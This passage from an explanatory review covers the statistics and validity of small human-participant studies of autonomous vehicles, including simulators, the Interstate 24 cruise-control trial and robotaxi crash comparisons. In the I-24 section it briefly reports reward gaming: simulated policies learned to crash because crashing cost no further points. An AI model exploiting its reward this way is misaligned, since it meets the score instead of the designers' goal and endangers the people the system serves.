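A questionnaire at the end of a drive reduces the whole drive to a few numbers. To find out when people felt unsafe, researchers can ask them to report it during the drive, as Scarì and colleagues did with buttons on the steering wheel. Van Elburg and colleagues had 32 people rate their comfort with a knob, from 0 (extremely uncomfortable) to 10 (extremely comfortable), while a simulated car drove them. Comfort dropped when the car cornered and braked and recovered as the ride continued, which a single score at the end would not have shown.

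A passenger can give ratings by turning a knob, but a driver in the middle of a merge has no free hand to do so. More frequent measurement also isn't always better. Van Elburg and colleagues cite a comparison in which separate ratings on a smartphone were more repeatable and less biased than continuous pressing.

Another option is to cut the drive into short pieces. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025) collected 141,628 ratings of video clips from 2,164 people online and used them to infer how perceived risk rises and falls during an event. The sample is very large for this field, but the participants only watched, and the researchers removed rating sequences that didn't fit the group's general pattern, which must make people look more alike than they were.

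Drivers can give reasons in comments, which they can't do with numbers. Tang and colleagues collected comments by having drivers think aloud, but talking takes some attention away from driving, and somebody has to interpret what people say. George and colleagues used written answers after the drives. Two researchers independently noted which factors the participants had mentioned, and agreed on 38 of 57 before discussing the rest.

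Physiological signals are harder to fake than questionnaire answers, but one signal can have several causes. Skin, for example, conducts electricity slightly better when a person sweats. Van Elburg and colleagues note that fear, motion sickness and mental effort all have a similar effect on skin conductance, and a simulator can produce all three at once.

Facial expressions were even less useful in their experiment. Software could analyse the expressions of 24 participants, and 15 of them showed no detectable reaction to the critical event. Of the nine who did react, eight looked happy, and fear was never the main expression. A neural network that estimated perceived risk from the car's movements and skin conductance worked better, and its estimates matched the participants' reports well. But the network was judged against those reports, so the match doesn't show that its estimates are free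 of the reports' biases.

### Frightening and dangerous are different things

The best reason to ask people how they feel is that their discomfort matters even if nothing hits them. If an AV frightens or confuses other drivers every morning, it harms them, and they have good reason to object to more such cars.

The cause of a drop in comfort may not show in the car's recorded path. In the experiment by van Elburg and colleagues, the simulated car stopped at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian crossing in front of it. Apart from the length of the stop, the car moved in exactly the same way with or without the pedestrian. The pedestrian made no difference to comfort when the car drove gently, but doubled the drop in comfort when it drove more briskly.

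Ratings are much weaker evidence about crashes. George and colleagues found hints that people felt safer in drives where they spent longer in the oncoming lane, and report no link between feeling safe and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. These are exploratory results from many comparisons, so they could easily be chance. Still, if feeling safe were a good guide to being safe, we would expect people to feel less safe when they spent longer in the oncoming lane or came closer to hitting the motorcyclist.

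People also can't rate a danger they haven't seen, like the AVs that some drivers in New York overlooked.

Safe driving can also get a low rating. An AV that brakes hard for a child behind a parked van may terrify the driver following it, who never sees the child and rates the car 1 out of 7.

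## What ten or twenty participants can establish

Even a good questionnaire doesn't show how far the answers of ten or twenty people apply to anyone else. A sample that small can support some conclusions quite firmly, but others would require thousands of encounters. A simple calculation shows that several of the counts in these studies are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Ten of eleven

After sharing the track with Abdelrahman's AV, ten of the eleven participants (91%) rated its driving as equal to or better than human driving. Eleven other people might have produced a different percentage. A *confidence interval* is a range of values for the true percentage that fit the count reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals would contain the true percentage in at least 95% of repeated studies.

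Let p be the share of favourable answers among all the people he might have recruited. The lower end of the exact interval is the p at which ten or more favourable answers out of eleven would occur only 2.5% of the time:

11p¹⁰(1 − p) + p¹¹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.59

The upper end is the p at which ten or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

1 − p¹¹ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.998

The true figure could therefore plausibly lie anywhere from 59% to 99.8%, so most people like these participants would probably answer favourably. Seven of the eleven also rated the AV better than human drivers. The interval for that answer is 31% to 89%, so this could well be a minority view.

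These intervals account only for chance variation in who took part, not for errors caused by an ambiguous question or by participants who want to please the experimenter.

### Eight to two

In Milan, eight of ten participants felt safer in the traffic with more AVs, and two in the traffic with fewer. A *sign test* compares such a split with coin tosses. Ten tosses have 1,024 equally likely outcomes, and 112 of them contain at least eight heads or at least eight tails, so the *p-value* is 112 / 1,024 ≈ 0.11. Ferrarotti and colleagues counted a seven-to-three split in overall preference, which gives a p-value of 352 / 1,024 ≈ 0.34. The five-to-four split on smoothness is as even as nine answers can be, so its p-value is 1.

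The P value of 0.11 is the probability of a split at least this uneven if people have no preference and the test's other assumptions hold. It is not an 11% chance that the participants had no real preference, which is a common misreading that *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* warns against. One of the test's assumptions is that the ten answers are independent. If all ten drivers met the same badly timed car, their answers were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than 0.11 suggests.

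AVs may still have made a difference to how safe people felt. The eight-to-two split is a reasonable hint that they did, and a team could follow it up with more participants.

### No crashes in ten laps

Abdelrahman's AV drove ten laps alone without a crash. If it crashes with probability p on each lap, the chance of ten clean laps is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten clean laps rule out only crash rates above roughly 26%. A two-sided 95% interval, which puts 2.5% at each end, extends to 31%.

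*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends calculating an upper confidence limit on the rate of bad reactions in small medical studies where none occur. For n trials without an event, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the event rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. Ruling out a crash rate above 1% would therefore take about 300 laps without a crash.

Engineers who test cars on real roads use the same logic. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the formula from ISO 21448, an international safety standard:

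distance to drive without a hazardous event = −ln(α) / acceptable rate

Here α is the accepted risk of passing a car that is too dangerous. With α = 0.05, −ln(α) is about 3, so if the acceptable rate is one event per million kilometres, the car must drive about 3 million kilometres without one. If an event occurs, the car has failed. Engineers can't keep driving until the average looks better, because that would raise the risk of passing a dangerous car above α. A laboratory also raises this risk if it adds laps after a crash until the rate looks acceptable.

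Even 26% is probably too low for Abdelrahman's AV, because the formula assumes ten independent trials. All ten lap times were between 59.54 and 59.82 seconds, so the AV may have driven almost the same lap ten times, which would tell us little about how it would handle a slightly different one.

### Fifty-five laps from eleven people

The same problem arises with people. Abdelrahman's eleven participants drove five shared laps each, 55 in total, but an aggressive driver is likely to be aggressive on all five. Such measurements, called *clustered data*, carry less information than the same number of measurements from different people.

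The *design effect* measures how much less:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of measurements per person. ICC is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between people. It is 0 if one person's laps are no more alike than laps by different people, and 1 if all of a person's laps are the same. Dividing the number of laps by the design effect gives the number of independent laps that would provide the same amount of information.

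| ICC | Design effect with m = 5 | What 55 laps are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 18 |
| 1 | 5 | 11 |

If the laps were independent, the 25% failure rate (14 of 55) would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. With an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.5, the margin is about 20 points.

Nobody can calculate the real ICC, because Abdelrahman reports failures by gaming skill rather than by person. It may well be high, because one of the two beginners could not produce a valid lap even when driving alone and might account for all four of the beginners' failed laps.

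Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that ignoring this clustering makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) includes inflating the sample size in this way.

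Clustering also weakens the case for Abdelrahman's driving academies. The self-rated pros cooperated successfully in 22 of 25 laps and everyone else in 19 of 30. If every lap were independent, 14 failures scattered at random over the 55 laps would split at least this unevenly between the two groups about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.06). A design effect of 3 raises the p-value to roughly 0.2. The pros may have been better at cooperating, but a comparison of five people with six can't show this unless the difference is very large and consistent.

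### Three collisions against eleven

Scarì and colleagues write that their AV interacted with drivers "without significantly increasing collision risk". The experiment can't show that the AV was as safe as a person, though a hurried reader could take the phrase that way.

Counting each merge once, there were 3 collisions in 200 merges between two people and 11 in 400 merges with the AV (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.4). Counting each human-human merge twice would change the first figure to 3 in 400 and lower p to about 0.06. Even with the correct count, the result is compatible with a wide range of true differences. The 95% interval runs from 1.8 percentage points in the AV's favour to 3.6 points against it. As a ratio, the AV's collision rate could be anything from half the human rate to about ten times it. Clustering makes the range wider still, since the 400 merges came from 20 people.

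Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a conventional p-value can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never for it. A study with two participants would almost never find a significant difference in collisions, however dangerous the AV was.

When events are rare, differences are hard to establish even in large tests without human participants. *MOVER* (2026) compares versions of a driving planner on 15,357 automated collision checks. One version had 29 collisions and another had 18, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.14, treating collisions as independent).

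### Testing for "no worse than a person"

A team that wants to claim that its AV is as safe as a human driver needs a *non-inferiority test*. The test comes from medicine, where researchers use it to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment is not much worse than the usual one. They choose a *margin*, the largest loss they would accept, and then calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the treatments. The new treatment passes only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. According to *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov*, researchers must justify the margin and fix it when planning the trial. Otherwise they could pick one that their results already satisfy.

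Suppose people collide in 1% of merges, and the team will accept an AV that is up to one percentage point worse. The number of independent encounters needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.01² ≈ 1,200

The 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the risk of passing an AV that is worse than a person by the full margin. The 0.842 gives the study 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of passing an AV that is exactly as safe as a person. The last 0.01 is the margin. Because n is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, a margin of half a percentage point would need four times as many encounters, nearly 5,000 per group.

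These encounters must also be independent. If each participant contributes 20 encounters and the ICC is only 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The team then needs about 2,400 encounters per group, from 120 people. A within-subject design could reduce these numbers, because differences between people partly cancel, but twenty participants would still be far too few.

Even a one-point margin would allow the AV to collide twice as often as a person. Margins in medicine are often much larger. Among the UK trials in *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* that stated the margin as a difference between two percentages, the median was 8 points. That may be sensible when a treatment fails 40% of patients, but on this merging lane an AV could pass while crashing nine times as often as a person.

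Researchers in other fields also skip the non-inferiority test when they shouldn't. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles. In seven of them, the researchers tested for a difference, found no significant one and claimed non-inferiority.

Small teams are more likely to get a useful result from ratings than from collisions. They could use equivalence testing, which *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* describes as a test of whether any difference is too small to matter in practice. For example, a team might decide beforehand that half a point of perceived safety is the smallest difference worth caring about, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within half a point of zero.

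### How many people a preference needs

Twenty participants are enough to detect a strong preference. At the usual 5% threshold, a sign test on twenty people needs a split of at least 15 to 5. If 80% of drivers prefer one kind of traffic, twenty participants will split that unevenly about 80% of the time. If the true figure is 70%, they will do so only 42% of the time. Detecting a 70/30 preference with 80% power takes about 47 people, or 49 by an exact calculation.

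A study with ten participants is much less likely to detect a preference than one with twenty. The ten must split at least nine to one for the result to be statistically significant, since eight to two gives a p-value of 0.11. If 80% of people truly share the preference, a study of ten will get a significant split in that direction 38% of the time, and if 70% do, only 15% of the time, so the Milan team could easily have missed a real preference.

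Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. If 70% of drivers prefer the traffic with more AVs, a ten-person study will find a significant preference for it only if at least nine participants prefer it. Any significant result in that direction will therefore show a preference of 90% or more, at least 20 points too high. If only the significant results appear in journals, readers will think the preference is much stronger than it is. The remedy is to publish every result with its interval.

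Few teams report how likely their study was to succeed. *A study on the effects of mixed explicit and implicit communications* (2024), about how people interact with artificial agents, is an exception. The researchers simulated their experiment a thousand times and found that with 25 participants, the results would clearly support one of their hypotheses only 41% of the time. In a follow-up experiment, the figure was 90% for how efficient the interaction felt on a difficult task. Whether a study is big enough can therefore depend on the measure.

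Ratings from repeated encounters are a cheaper way to gain power than recruiting more people. What matters here is the *standardised difference*: the average gap between two conditions divided by how much that gap varies from person to person. Detecting a standardised difference d in a within-subject design, with 80% power, takes roughly

n = 7.85 / d² + 2

If people rate the AV half a point lower on average, and this gap has a standard deviation of one point across people, the effect size (d) is 0.5 and a study needs about 34 people to detect it reliably. With twenty people, a study can reliably detect only gaps of about 0.66 points or more.

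*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* reports on a set of psychology experiments that measured each person many times in each condition. Their average d was 0.76. With only one measurement per condition, it would have been 0.24. By the formula above, the larger effect requires about 16 people and the smaller about 140. Averaging removes much of the random variation in each person's answers, which makes the comparison within each person more precise. Ten merges per condition, as in Delft, are therefore well worth the time, but they don't substitute for a larger sample.

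### One policy is a sample of one

These experiments sample trained policies as well as participants. Abdelrahman concludes that an AV trained by deep reinforcement learning can reach human driving performance, but his participants encountered only one trained policy. A number called the *seed* fixes the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting weights, and training again with another seed can produce a car that drives quite differently.

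Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained ten policies with each of two methods for their hardest simulated traffic. They counted "catastrophes", drives whose safety cost was more than four times the permitted amount. One method had fewer catastrophes on nine of the ten seeds, but a team that trained only one policy with each method could have picked the tenth seed and seen no improvement.

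The average catastrophe rate was 31.6% for one method and 19.4% for the other, with a 95% interval for the reduction of about 3 to 22 points. Tetteh and Fleming calculated the interval by treating each seed as one observation, as a driving study should treat each participant. They also trained a second set of policies with the better method's settings, and its catastrophe rate differed from the first set's by 8.2 points. They reasonably conclude that the improvement is real but its size is uncertain.

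Not every method varies this much. In *CLOVER* (2026), three training runs of a planner scored 94.488, 94.502 and 94.492 on a fixed benchmark. Nobody can know how much their own method varies without training it more than once. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even thirty can be too few if a few runs go very badly.

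Even a single policy can get different results in the same test. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran one driving policy repeatedly in CARLA, the simulator that Scarì and colleagues also used. Runs with the same settings and traffic seed scored either 53.7 or 32.2. They were identical until a collision, after which the physics software produced different outcomes.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A company that plans to put one finished policy on the road needs to test only that policy. A researcher who claims that a method, such as self-play or a new reward, makes cars easier to share a road with should train several policies and divide the participants among them. If the team can test only one, it should say how it chose that policy, because the best of twenty is not typical of what the method produces.

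### One track is also a sample of one

Abdelrahman used one track, the Milan team used one roundabout, and Scarì and colleagues used one merging lane. All 55 shared laps have the same bends and borders, so one awkward corner could have caused many of the failures. Adding a thousand participants would give a very precise estimate of the failure rate on this track, but the rate on another track would remain just as uncertain. Data from only one track also can't be used to estimate how much tracks differ.

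How a team picks its scenarios also affects what it can do with the results. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, distinguish testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a car will fail. A team looking for faults can choose the hardest situations it can think of, but a team estimating a failure rate has to draw situations in proportion to how often the car will meet them, or weight the results to match.

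Driving studies nearly always choose difficult situations. The teams in Delft and New York both controlled how the two cars arrived, which is a good way to produce an interaction in a short session. But the AV's 2.75% collision rate in Delft was measured in merges set up this way, and nobody knows what share of ordinary merges are like them.

Adding a few scenarios would help, even with the same total number of merges. Each of the twenty participants could drive five merges on each of four ramps instead of twenty on one. The team would then at least find out whether the AV does badly on all the ramps or only on short ones.

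### Who takes part

A confidence interval describes what would happen if the team recruited more people in the same way. A survey of ten thousand students would have very narrow intervals, but they would apply only to students.

The participants in Milan were between 22 and 33 years old. Those in Delft had an average age of 25.7, and 14 of the 20 were men. None of the Delft participants wore glasses or contact lenses, because the eye trackers required this. Larger studies can have equally narrow samples. For *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), researchers in Sydney emailed university students and recruited 63 drivers, 51 of them under 30. They excluded anyone with a history of motion sickness.

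Young drivers with good eyesight who are used to screens may cope unusually well with a strange car, but they may also take more risks. A problem that mostly affects drivers over 70 will not show up in student samples, however many students take part. A team with money for only twenty people could recruit ten students and ten older drivers. It couldn't compare the two groups very precisely, but it would notice if the older drivers had serious trouble.

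The Sydney experiment also shows why the total number of participants can be misleading. Each driver drove with four different shares of automated trucks in traffic, so comparisons between those shares are based on 63 people. But each driver saw only one of four road layouts, so a comparison between two layouts is based on about 16 people in each group, even though the analysis includes 241 drives.

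### What eleven people are good for

A study with eleven participants is still worth running, because small studies are very good at finding common problems.

Suppose an AV does something that causes trouble for 30% of drivers. The chance that none of eleven participants has trouble with it is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%, so the study has about a 98% chance of revealing the problem. If the problem affects only 5% of drivers, the chance of revealing it is 1 − 0.95¹¹, or about 43%.

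| Share of drivers affected | 11 participants | 20 participants | 50 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 69% | 88% | 99% |
| 5% | 43% | 64% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 39% |

These figures assume that the participants resemble the drivers the AV will meet, that the problem appears during the session and that somebody notices it. A team needs 59 participants to have a 95% chance of catching a problem that affects one driver in twenty.

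One case is also enough to prove that a fault exists, without a significance test. Abdelrahman's AV, for example, drove into the border to get away from an aggressive participant. The developer can fix the fault, invite another eleven people and look for the next fault. Several small rounds like this will usually improve a car more than one large study of a version with an obvious flaw.

A list of faults does not measure safety, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing a hundred of those would make less difference than fixing one that appears every week. Eleven people will tend to find the frequent faults, which is useful, but rarer and more serious ones could easily remain even if they find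 nothing in a session.

### A reporting checklist

Most of the problems above are much easier to judge if the paper gives the reader the right numbers. A report on a small driving study should include:

1. How the team recruited participants, their ages and driving experience, and how many people it turned away or lost to sickness.
2. The number of participants, the number of encounters per participant and the number of separate encounters, with each meeting between two people counted once.
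3. Results for each participant, without names, so that readers can estimate the ICC themselves.
4. Which parts of the controller are learned, how many policies the team trained, with which seeds, and how it chose the one that participants met.
5. How many tracks, junctions or merges the team used, why it chose them, and the results for each.
6. The main measure, the smallest difference that would matter and the planned number of participants, all fixed before the first session.
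7. A confidence interval for every important percentage and difference, calculated in a way that allows for clustering.
8. For any claim that the AV is as safe as a person, the non-inferiority margin and the reason for choosing it.
9. The exact wording of every question and the result of every test, including those that found nothing.
10. A description of every collision, near miss and odd manoeuvre, with the number of participants who experienced it.

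## From the simulator to the road

A team can recruit enough people, train several policies and still learn only how people drive in a simulator. For a result to hold on the road, the simulator must preserve the difference the team wants to measure, such as how much harder people brake for an AV than for a human driver, but it doesn't have to be realistic in every respect.

### Relative and absolute validity

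A simulator has *relative validity* for an effect if the effect goes in the same direction as on a real road, and *absolute validity* if it is also about the same size. In this invented example, drivers brake when another car merges in front of them, and the figures are their decelerations in metres per second squared.

| | A person merges | An AV merges | Difference | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
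| Real road | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | – |
| Simulator A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | Absolute |
| Simulator B | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | Relative |
| Simulator C | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | Neither |

Both braking figures from Simulator A are wrong, but the difference between them is accurate, which is enough to compare AVs with human drivers. A developer using Simulator B would correctly conclude that the AV makes people brake harder, but would overestimate how much harder.

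Researchers have often checked simulators against real driving, with mixed results. Of 44 studies that made a direct comparison, about half found relative or absolute validity and a third found neither. Absolute validity is much rarer than relative validity. Another survey found only six demonstrations of it, three of them for speed. Even six may be too many, because researchers often infer absolute validity from the lack of a significant difference between simulator and road.

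The same simulator can also be valid for one measure and not for another. In one experiment, 15 car drivers and 20 professional truck drivers drove through a virtual copy of a real tunnel. The trucks kept the same position in the lane as real trucks, but their speeds were always too low. The cars' speeds were realistic, but their lane position had only relative validity. In a different tunnel experiment, people drove faster in the simulator than in reality. Because speed errors can go in either direction, researchers can't correct them by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

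A more expensive simulator isn't necessarily more valid. A fixed simulator with only part of a car's cab had relative validity in a study of distracted drivers, but one with a full cab on a platform that moved in all directions did not properly reproduce the difference between normal and hard braking. The tasks were different, so these results don't show that the cheaper simulator was better. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) used a fairer design, testing the same in-car system in five Daimler simulators, some fixed and some moving.

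Most validation studies measure speed, lane position or driving errors. A simulator that matches real driving on these measures may still distort how people react to a merging AV. To check, a team could repeat one gentle version of its merge on a closed track with a real car and a few of the same participants.

### What changes in a simulator

A human-human baseline cancels out only the simulator flaws that affect human-human and human-AV encounters equally. Suppose a policy slows down by 3 km/h to show that it will give way, while a person slows down by 10. Other drivers might notice both changes on a road but only the larger one on a screen, so the AV would seem harder to understand than it is.

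The lack of danger can have a similar effect. Shirado and colleagues found fewer crashes with small robot cars than with virtual ones, although nobody could be hurt in either. In a simulator, a driver can test whether an AV will always stop without any risk. The man in Greenwich who pulled out in front of every AV might have been more careful if he had been risking his own car and safety. People have less reason to test human drivers in this way, so a simulator may exaggerate the difference between encounters with AVs and encounters with human drivers, as well as the number of crashes.

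Weak cues about speed and distance in a simulator can hide an AV's effect on how people drive. If people brake about equally hard whether they mean to brake normally or sharply, the recordings won't show that an AV makes them brake more sharply.

A session is also too short for participants to learn how the AV behaves, although practice drives help them learn the simulator. Each driver in New York had 12 encounters with AVs, while someone who lives in a city with robotaxis may have that many in a week. A simulator study therefore mostly measures first impressions, which matter when AVs arrive in a new city but may be a poor guide to how drivers respond to AVs a year later.

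People who play driving games learn the controls faster, so their workload ratings probably reflect the encounter more than difficulty with steering. They are also used to crashing without consequences. A team can check whether gaming matters by comparing the AV–human difference among gamers with the difference among other participants, but with twenty participants it would detect only a large discrepancy.

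Simulator sickness removes people from the sample, as it did in New York and Milan, and this could affect the results. Suppose 5 of 20 people drop out. The other 15 rate the AV half a point lower than a human driver, but the 5 who left would have rated it two points lower because they are sensitive to abrupt movements. The average difference for all 20 would be (15 × 0.5 + 5 × 2) / 20 ≈ 0.9 points, but the team would report 0.5.

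If the five participants who left because of sickness would have felt the same about the AV as everyone else, losing them would only make the results less precise, but researchers can't check this after they have gone home. Asking for a rating after every encounter would help, because people who leave halfway would still provide some data. It would also help to report when each person left. Sickness may also change how the remaining participants drive, for example if they take bends slowly to avoid feeling worse.

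### Following and changing lanes near real AVs

On a real road, people drive a real car with real mirrors and could be hurt in a crash, but the early field experiments were no larger than the simulator studies. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) describes one with nine drivers, who followed an AV that either copied a human driver's speeds or used its own. The AV's own driving led to steadier traffic, less fuel use and a lower estimated crash risk. The car was the same in both conditions, so these differences came from how it drove.

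In another field test, 18 people accepted smaller gaps and kept shorter time gaps around AVs than around human-driven cars. In recordings of ordinary traffic, people also followed AVs more closely, and at a more constant distance. They may have trusted the AV, or a steady car may simply be easier to follow. Closer following leaves less time to react if the AV brakes unexpectedly, so a driver can be in more danger behind an AV even while feeling more relaxed.

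Chung and colleagues studied lane changes, which had received much less research. They extracted 7,636 lane changes from recordings by Waymo's cars in several American cities. In each lane change, one car moved into a lane in front of another. An algorithm sorted the drivers changing lanes into two groups according to how they moved, and did the same for the drivers behind them. In each case, the researchers labelled one group "cooperative" and the other "defective".

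| | AVs labelled cooperative | Human drivers labelled cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| When changing lanes | 69.0% | 57.9% |
| When another car moved in ahead | 33.1% | 26.1% |

AVs therefore came out as more cooperative in both positions. How people treated them is more interesting for a study of sharing the road. In the published counts, human drivers responded cooperatively to 173 of 533 lane changes by AVs (32%) and to 1,376 of 5,397 by other people (25%). If the lane changes are treated as independent, that difference is more than three times its standard error.

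The higher figure for AVs could mean that drivers were more courteous to them or that AVs more often forced drivers to brake, and we can't tell which from the recordings. Drivers in the "cooperative" group slowed down by 5 metres per second on average, and their hardest braking averaged almost 3 metres per second squared. Some were probably making room, but others may have braked because a car had just cut in front of them.

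The comparison between AVs and human drivers may also be slightly unfair to the humans. A Waymo car can measure its own movements more accurately than those of the cars around it, and measurement errors make a path look jerkier. Such errors would raise several of the features that counted against a lane-changer, such as its highest sideways acceleration. Chung and colleagues warn that the data contain inaccuracies and present the study mainly as a demonstration of their method.

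A simulator study could settle the question about courtesy fairly easily. Participants would encounter the same lane change, made by either a person or an AV, and then answer one question about whether they chose to make room. Their answers would distinguish polite drivers from alarmed ones.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In November 2022, a group of universities working with carmakers put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour near Nashville, Tennessee. They wanted to smooth out *stop-and-go waves*, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up without any obstacle ahead. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* that the fleet ran both learned and hand-designed controllers. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes one of the hand-designed controllers, which drove a single car.

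Most of the cars used a policy trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes its history. The policy was much narrower than the ones in the driving games. A person steered, and the policy only adjusted the cruise control, choosing a maximum speed and one of three following gaps (about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds). It based these choices partly on target speeds from a central server that monitored traffic further down the road.

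*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulator in which the team trained its policies. The first car repeats a real drive recorded on the same motorway, the learning car follows it, and 24 simulated drivers follow the learning car. An autonomous vehicle (AV) that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently when the car ahead brakes, so the cars behind it don't have to brake as hard. With AVs making up 4% of the traffic, fuel savings exceeded 15% on recordings with many stop-and-go waves. The waves shrank less when simulated drivers could change lanes and move into the gaps.

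The reward caused trouble here too. The first version subtracted points for fuel use and strong acceleration, and the simulated cars learned to crash, because a crashed car loses no more points. The second version gave a point for every time step and penalised gaps that were too small or too large, but crashes continued. They stopped with the third version, which counted the fuel used by the AV and the 24 cars behind it. The team lengthened the training drives at the same time, so it isn't clear which change helped.

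Test drives and the trial revealed other faults that had not appeared in the simulator. On the first day, the requested speed could jump to 59 miles per hour while the car was standing still. Some cars identified their direction of travel incorrectly, and the server later became too slow to send target speeds reliably. Drivers also reported uncomfortable changes of speed, which had not shown up as failures in simulated traffic. In response, the team stopped the policy from requesting a speed more than 5 miles per hour above the car's recent average or 15 below it.

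The drivers' main job was to operate the cars. Of the 702 people who responded to the announcement, 308 passed the checks and 170 came to the training session. The team asked them to drive a fixed route in an assigned lane, doing as many laps as they felt comfortable with or until the team called them back.

Jang and colleagues measured the effect on traffic with 276 roadside cameras, which recorded about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning. Cars close behind an AV varied less in speed and burned fuel at a lower rate than cars further back. In slower traffic on the last day, the scatter of speeds and accelerations measured 10.23 for cars within 300 metres behind an AV and 14.40 for those 300 to 600 metres behind. The area covered by the plotted speeds and accelerations was therefore about 16% smaller for the closer cars (1 − √(10.23/14.40)).

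This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AVs caused the improvement. Nobody knows how traffic would have flowed on the same mornings without them. The only day without AVs had bad weather, and the researchers consider comparisons between days unreliable. Comparing traffic at different distances from an AV is a poor substitute, because the AVs kept to particular lanes and stretches of road, where traffic may have been different anyway. Each distance band contained more than 2.5 million data points, but they came from only three mornings.

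Another problem with the fuel figures is that cars close behind an AV were also slower, and a slower car can burn less fuel per second but more per kilometre. For example, a car that burns 1 millilitre per second at 10 metres per second uses 100 millilitres per kilometre, while one that burns 1.2 millilitres per second at 15 metres per second uses 80.

Switching the policy on and off at random times over many weeks would give a much better answer. In a simulator, the team can replay the same morning with and without AVs, but it has to trust that its simulated drivers behave like real ones. Real commuters may react to the larger gaps by cutting in, following more calmly or getting annoyed, and a roadside camera can detect only some of these reactions.

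### When a robotaxi waits

Some of the best evidence that AVs confuse other drivers comes from videos that people have posted online. In *The Halting Problem* (2023), Brown, Broth and Vinkhuyzen studied such clips of Waymo and Tesla cars driving themselves, looking closely at moments when one road user has to let another go first. The cars had difficulty giving way clearly, and they sometimes failed to go when another driver gave way to them.

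The yielding AV in New York caused the same confusion, which suggests that the simulator reproduced a real problem. The videos can't show how common the problem is, since people are more likely to post an awkward encounter than an uneventful one.

Crash statistics are much better at measuring frequency. The basic comparison is a ratio:

(AV crashes ÷ AV miles) ÷ (human crashes ÷ human miles)

Suppose that robotaxis have driven 50 million miles with two serious crashes, and that human drivers have 0.25 serious crashes per million miles on similar roads. At the human rate, there would have been 12.5 crashes, so the robotaxis had 84% fewer (2 / 12.5 = 0.16). With only two crashes, though, the 95% interval runs from about 42% to 98% fewer. The robotaxis are very probably safer by this measure, but how much safer is uncertain even after 50 million miles.

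Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), a team at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven without a person at the wheel, up to January 2025, with a human benchmark. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. A simulator study with fifty participants could not produce this kind of evidence about crashes.

The human benchmark has to cover the same cities and kinds of road as the robotaxis, because a motorway mile is safer than a mile through a busy city centre. Researchers also need to count crashes the same way for both. A robotaxi company can record every scrape, while many people never report theirs to the police, so serious crashes usually give a fairer comparison than minor ones.

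A robotaxi can have a low crash rate and still often confuse other drivers. Crash counts leave out the times when a robotaxi and a driver wait 30 seconds for each other, or when a driver brakes hard and just misses it. The rate may even be low partly because other drivers have learned to leave extra room. To detect this confusion, developers would need records of delays and hard braking by nearby cars, and somebody would have to ask those drivers what they thought was happening.

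### The careful and competent driver

British law sets a higher standard than the average driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making AVs at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. Average crash rates include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so an AV can beat the average and still drive worse than a careful person.

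The guidance in UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, describes how a competent and careful driver would respond when another car cuts in, using a model with a fixed reaction time and braking force. This gives engineers a clear standard for avoiding a crash, but the model doesn't measure whether other drivers found the automated vehicle easy to deal with.

Neither the Act nor Regulation No. 157 requires a manufacturer to test its car with lay drivers in the surrounding traffic. Volunteers in simulator studies aren't necessarily the right benchmark. Some of Abdelrahman's participants ignored the lane rules, and licensed drivers in Delft collided in 1.5% of their merges with each other. A regulator who wanted a human baseline would have to decide whether to recruit typical drivers or careful ones. Typical drivers should judge what the AV is like to share the road with,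 because they are the people it will meet, but careful drivers should set the standard for its own driving.

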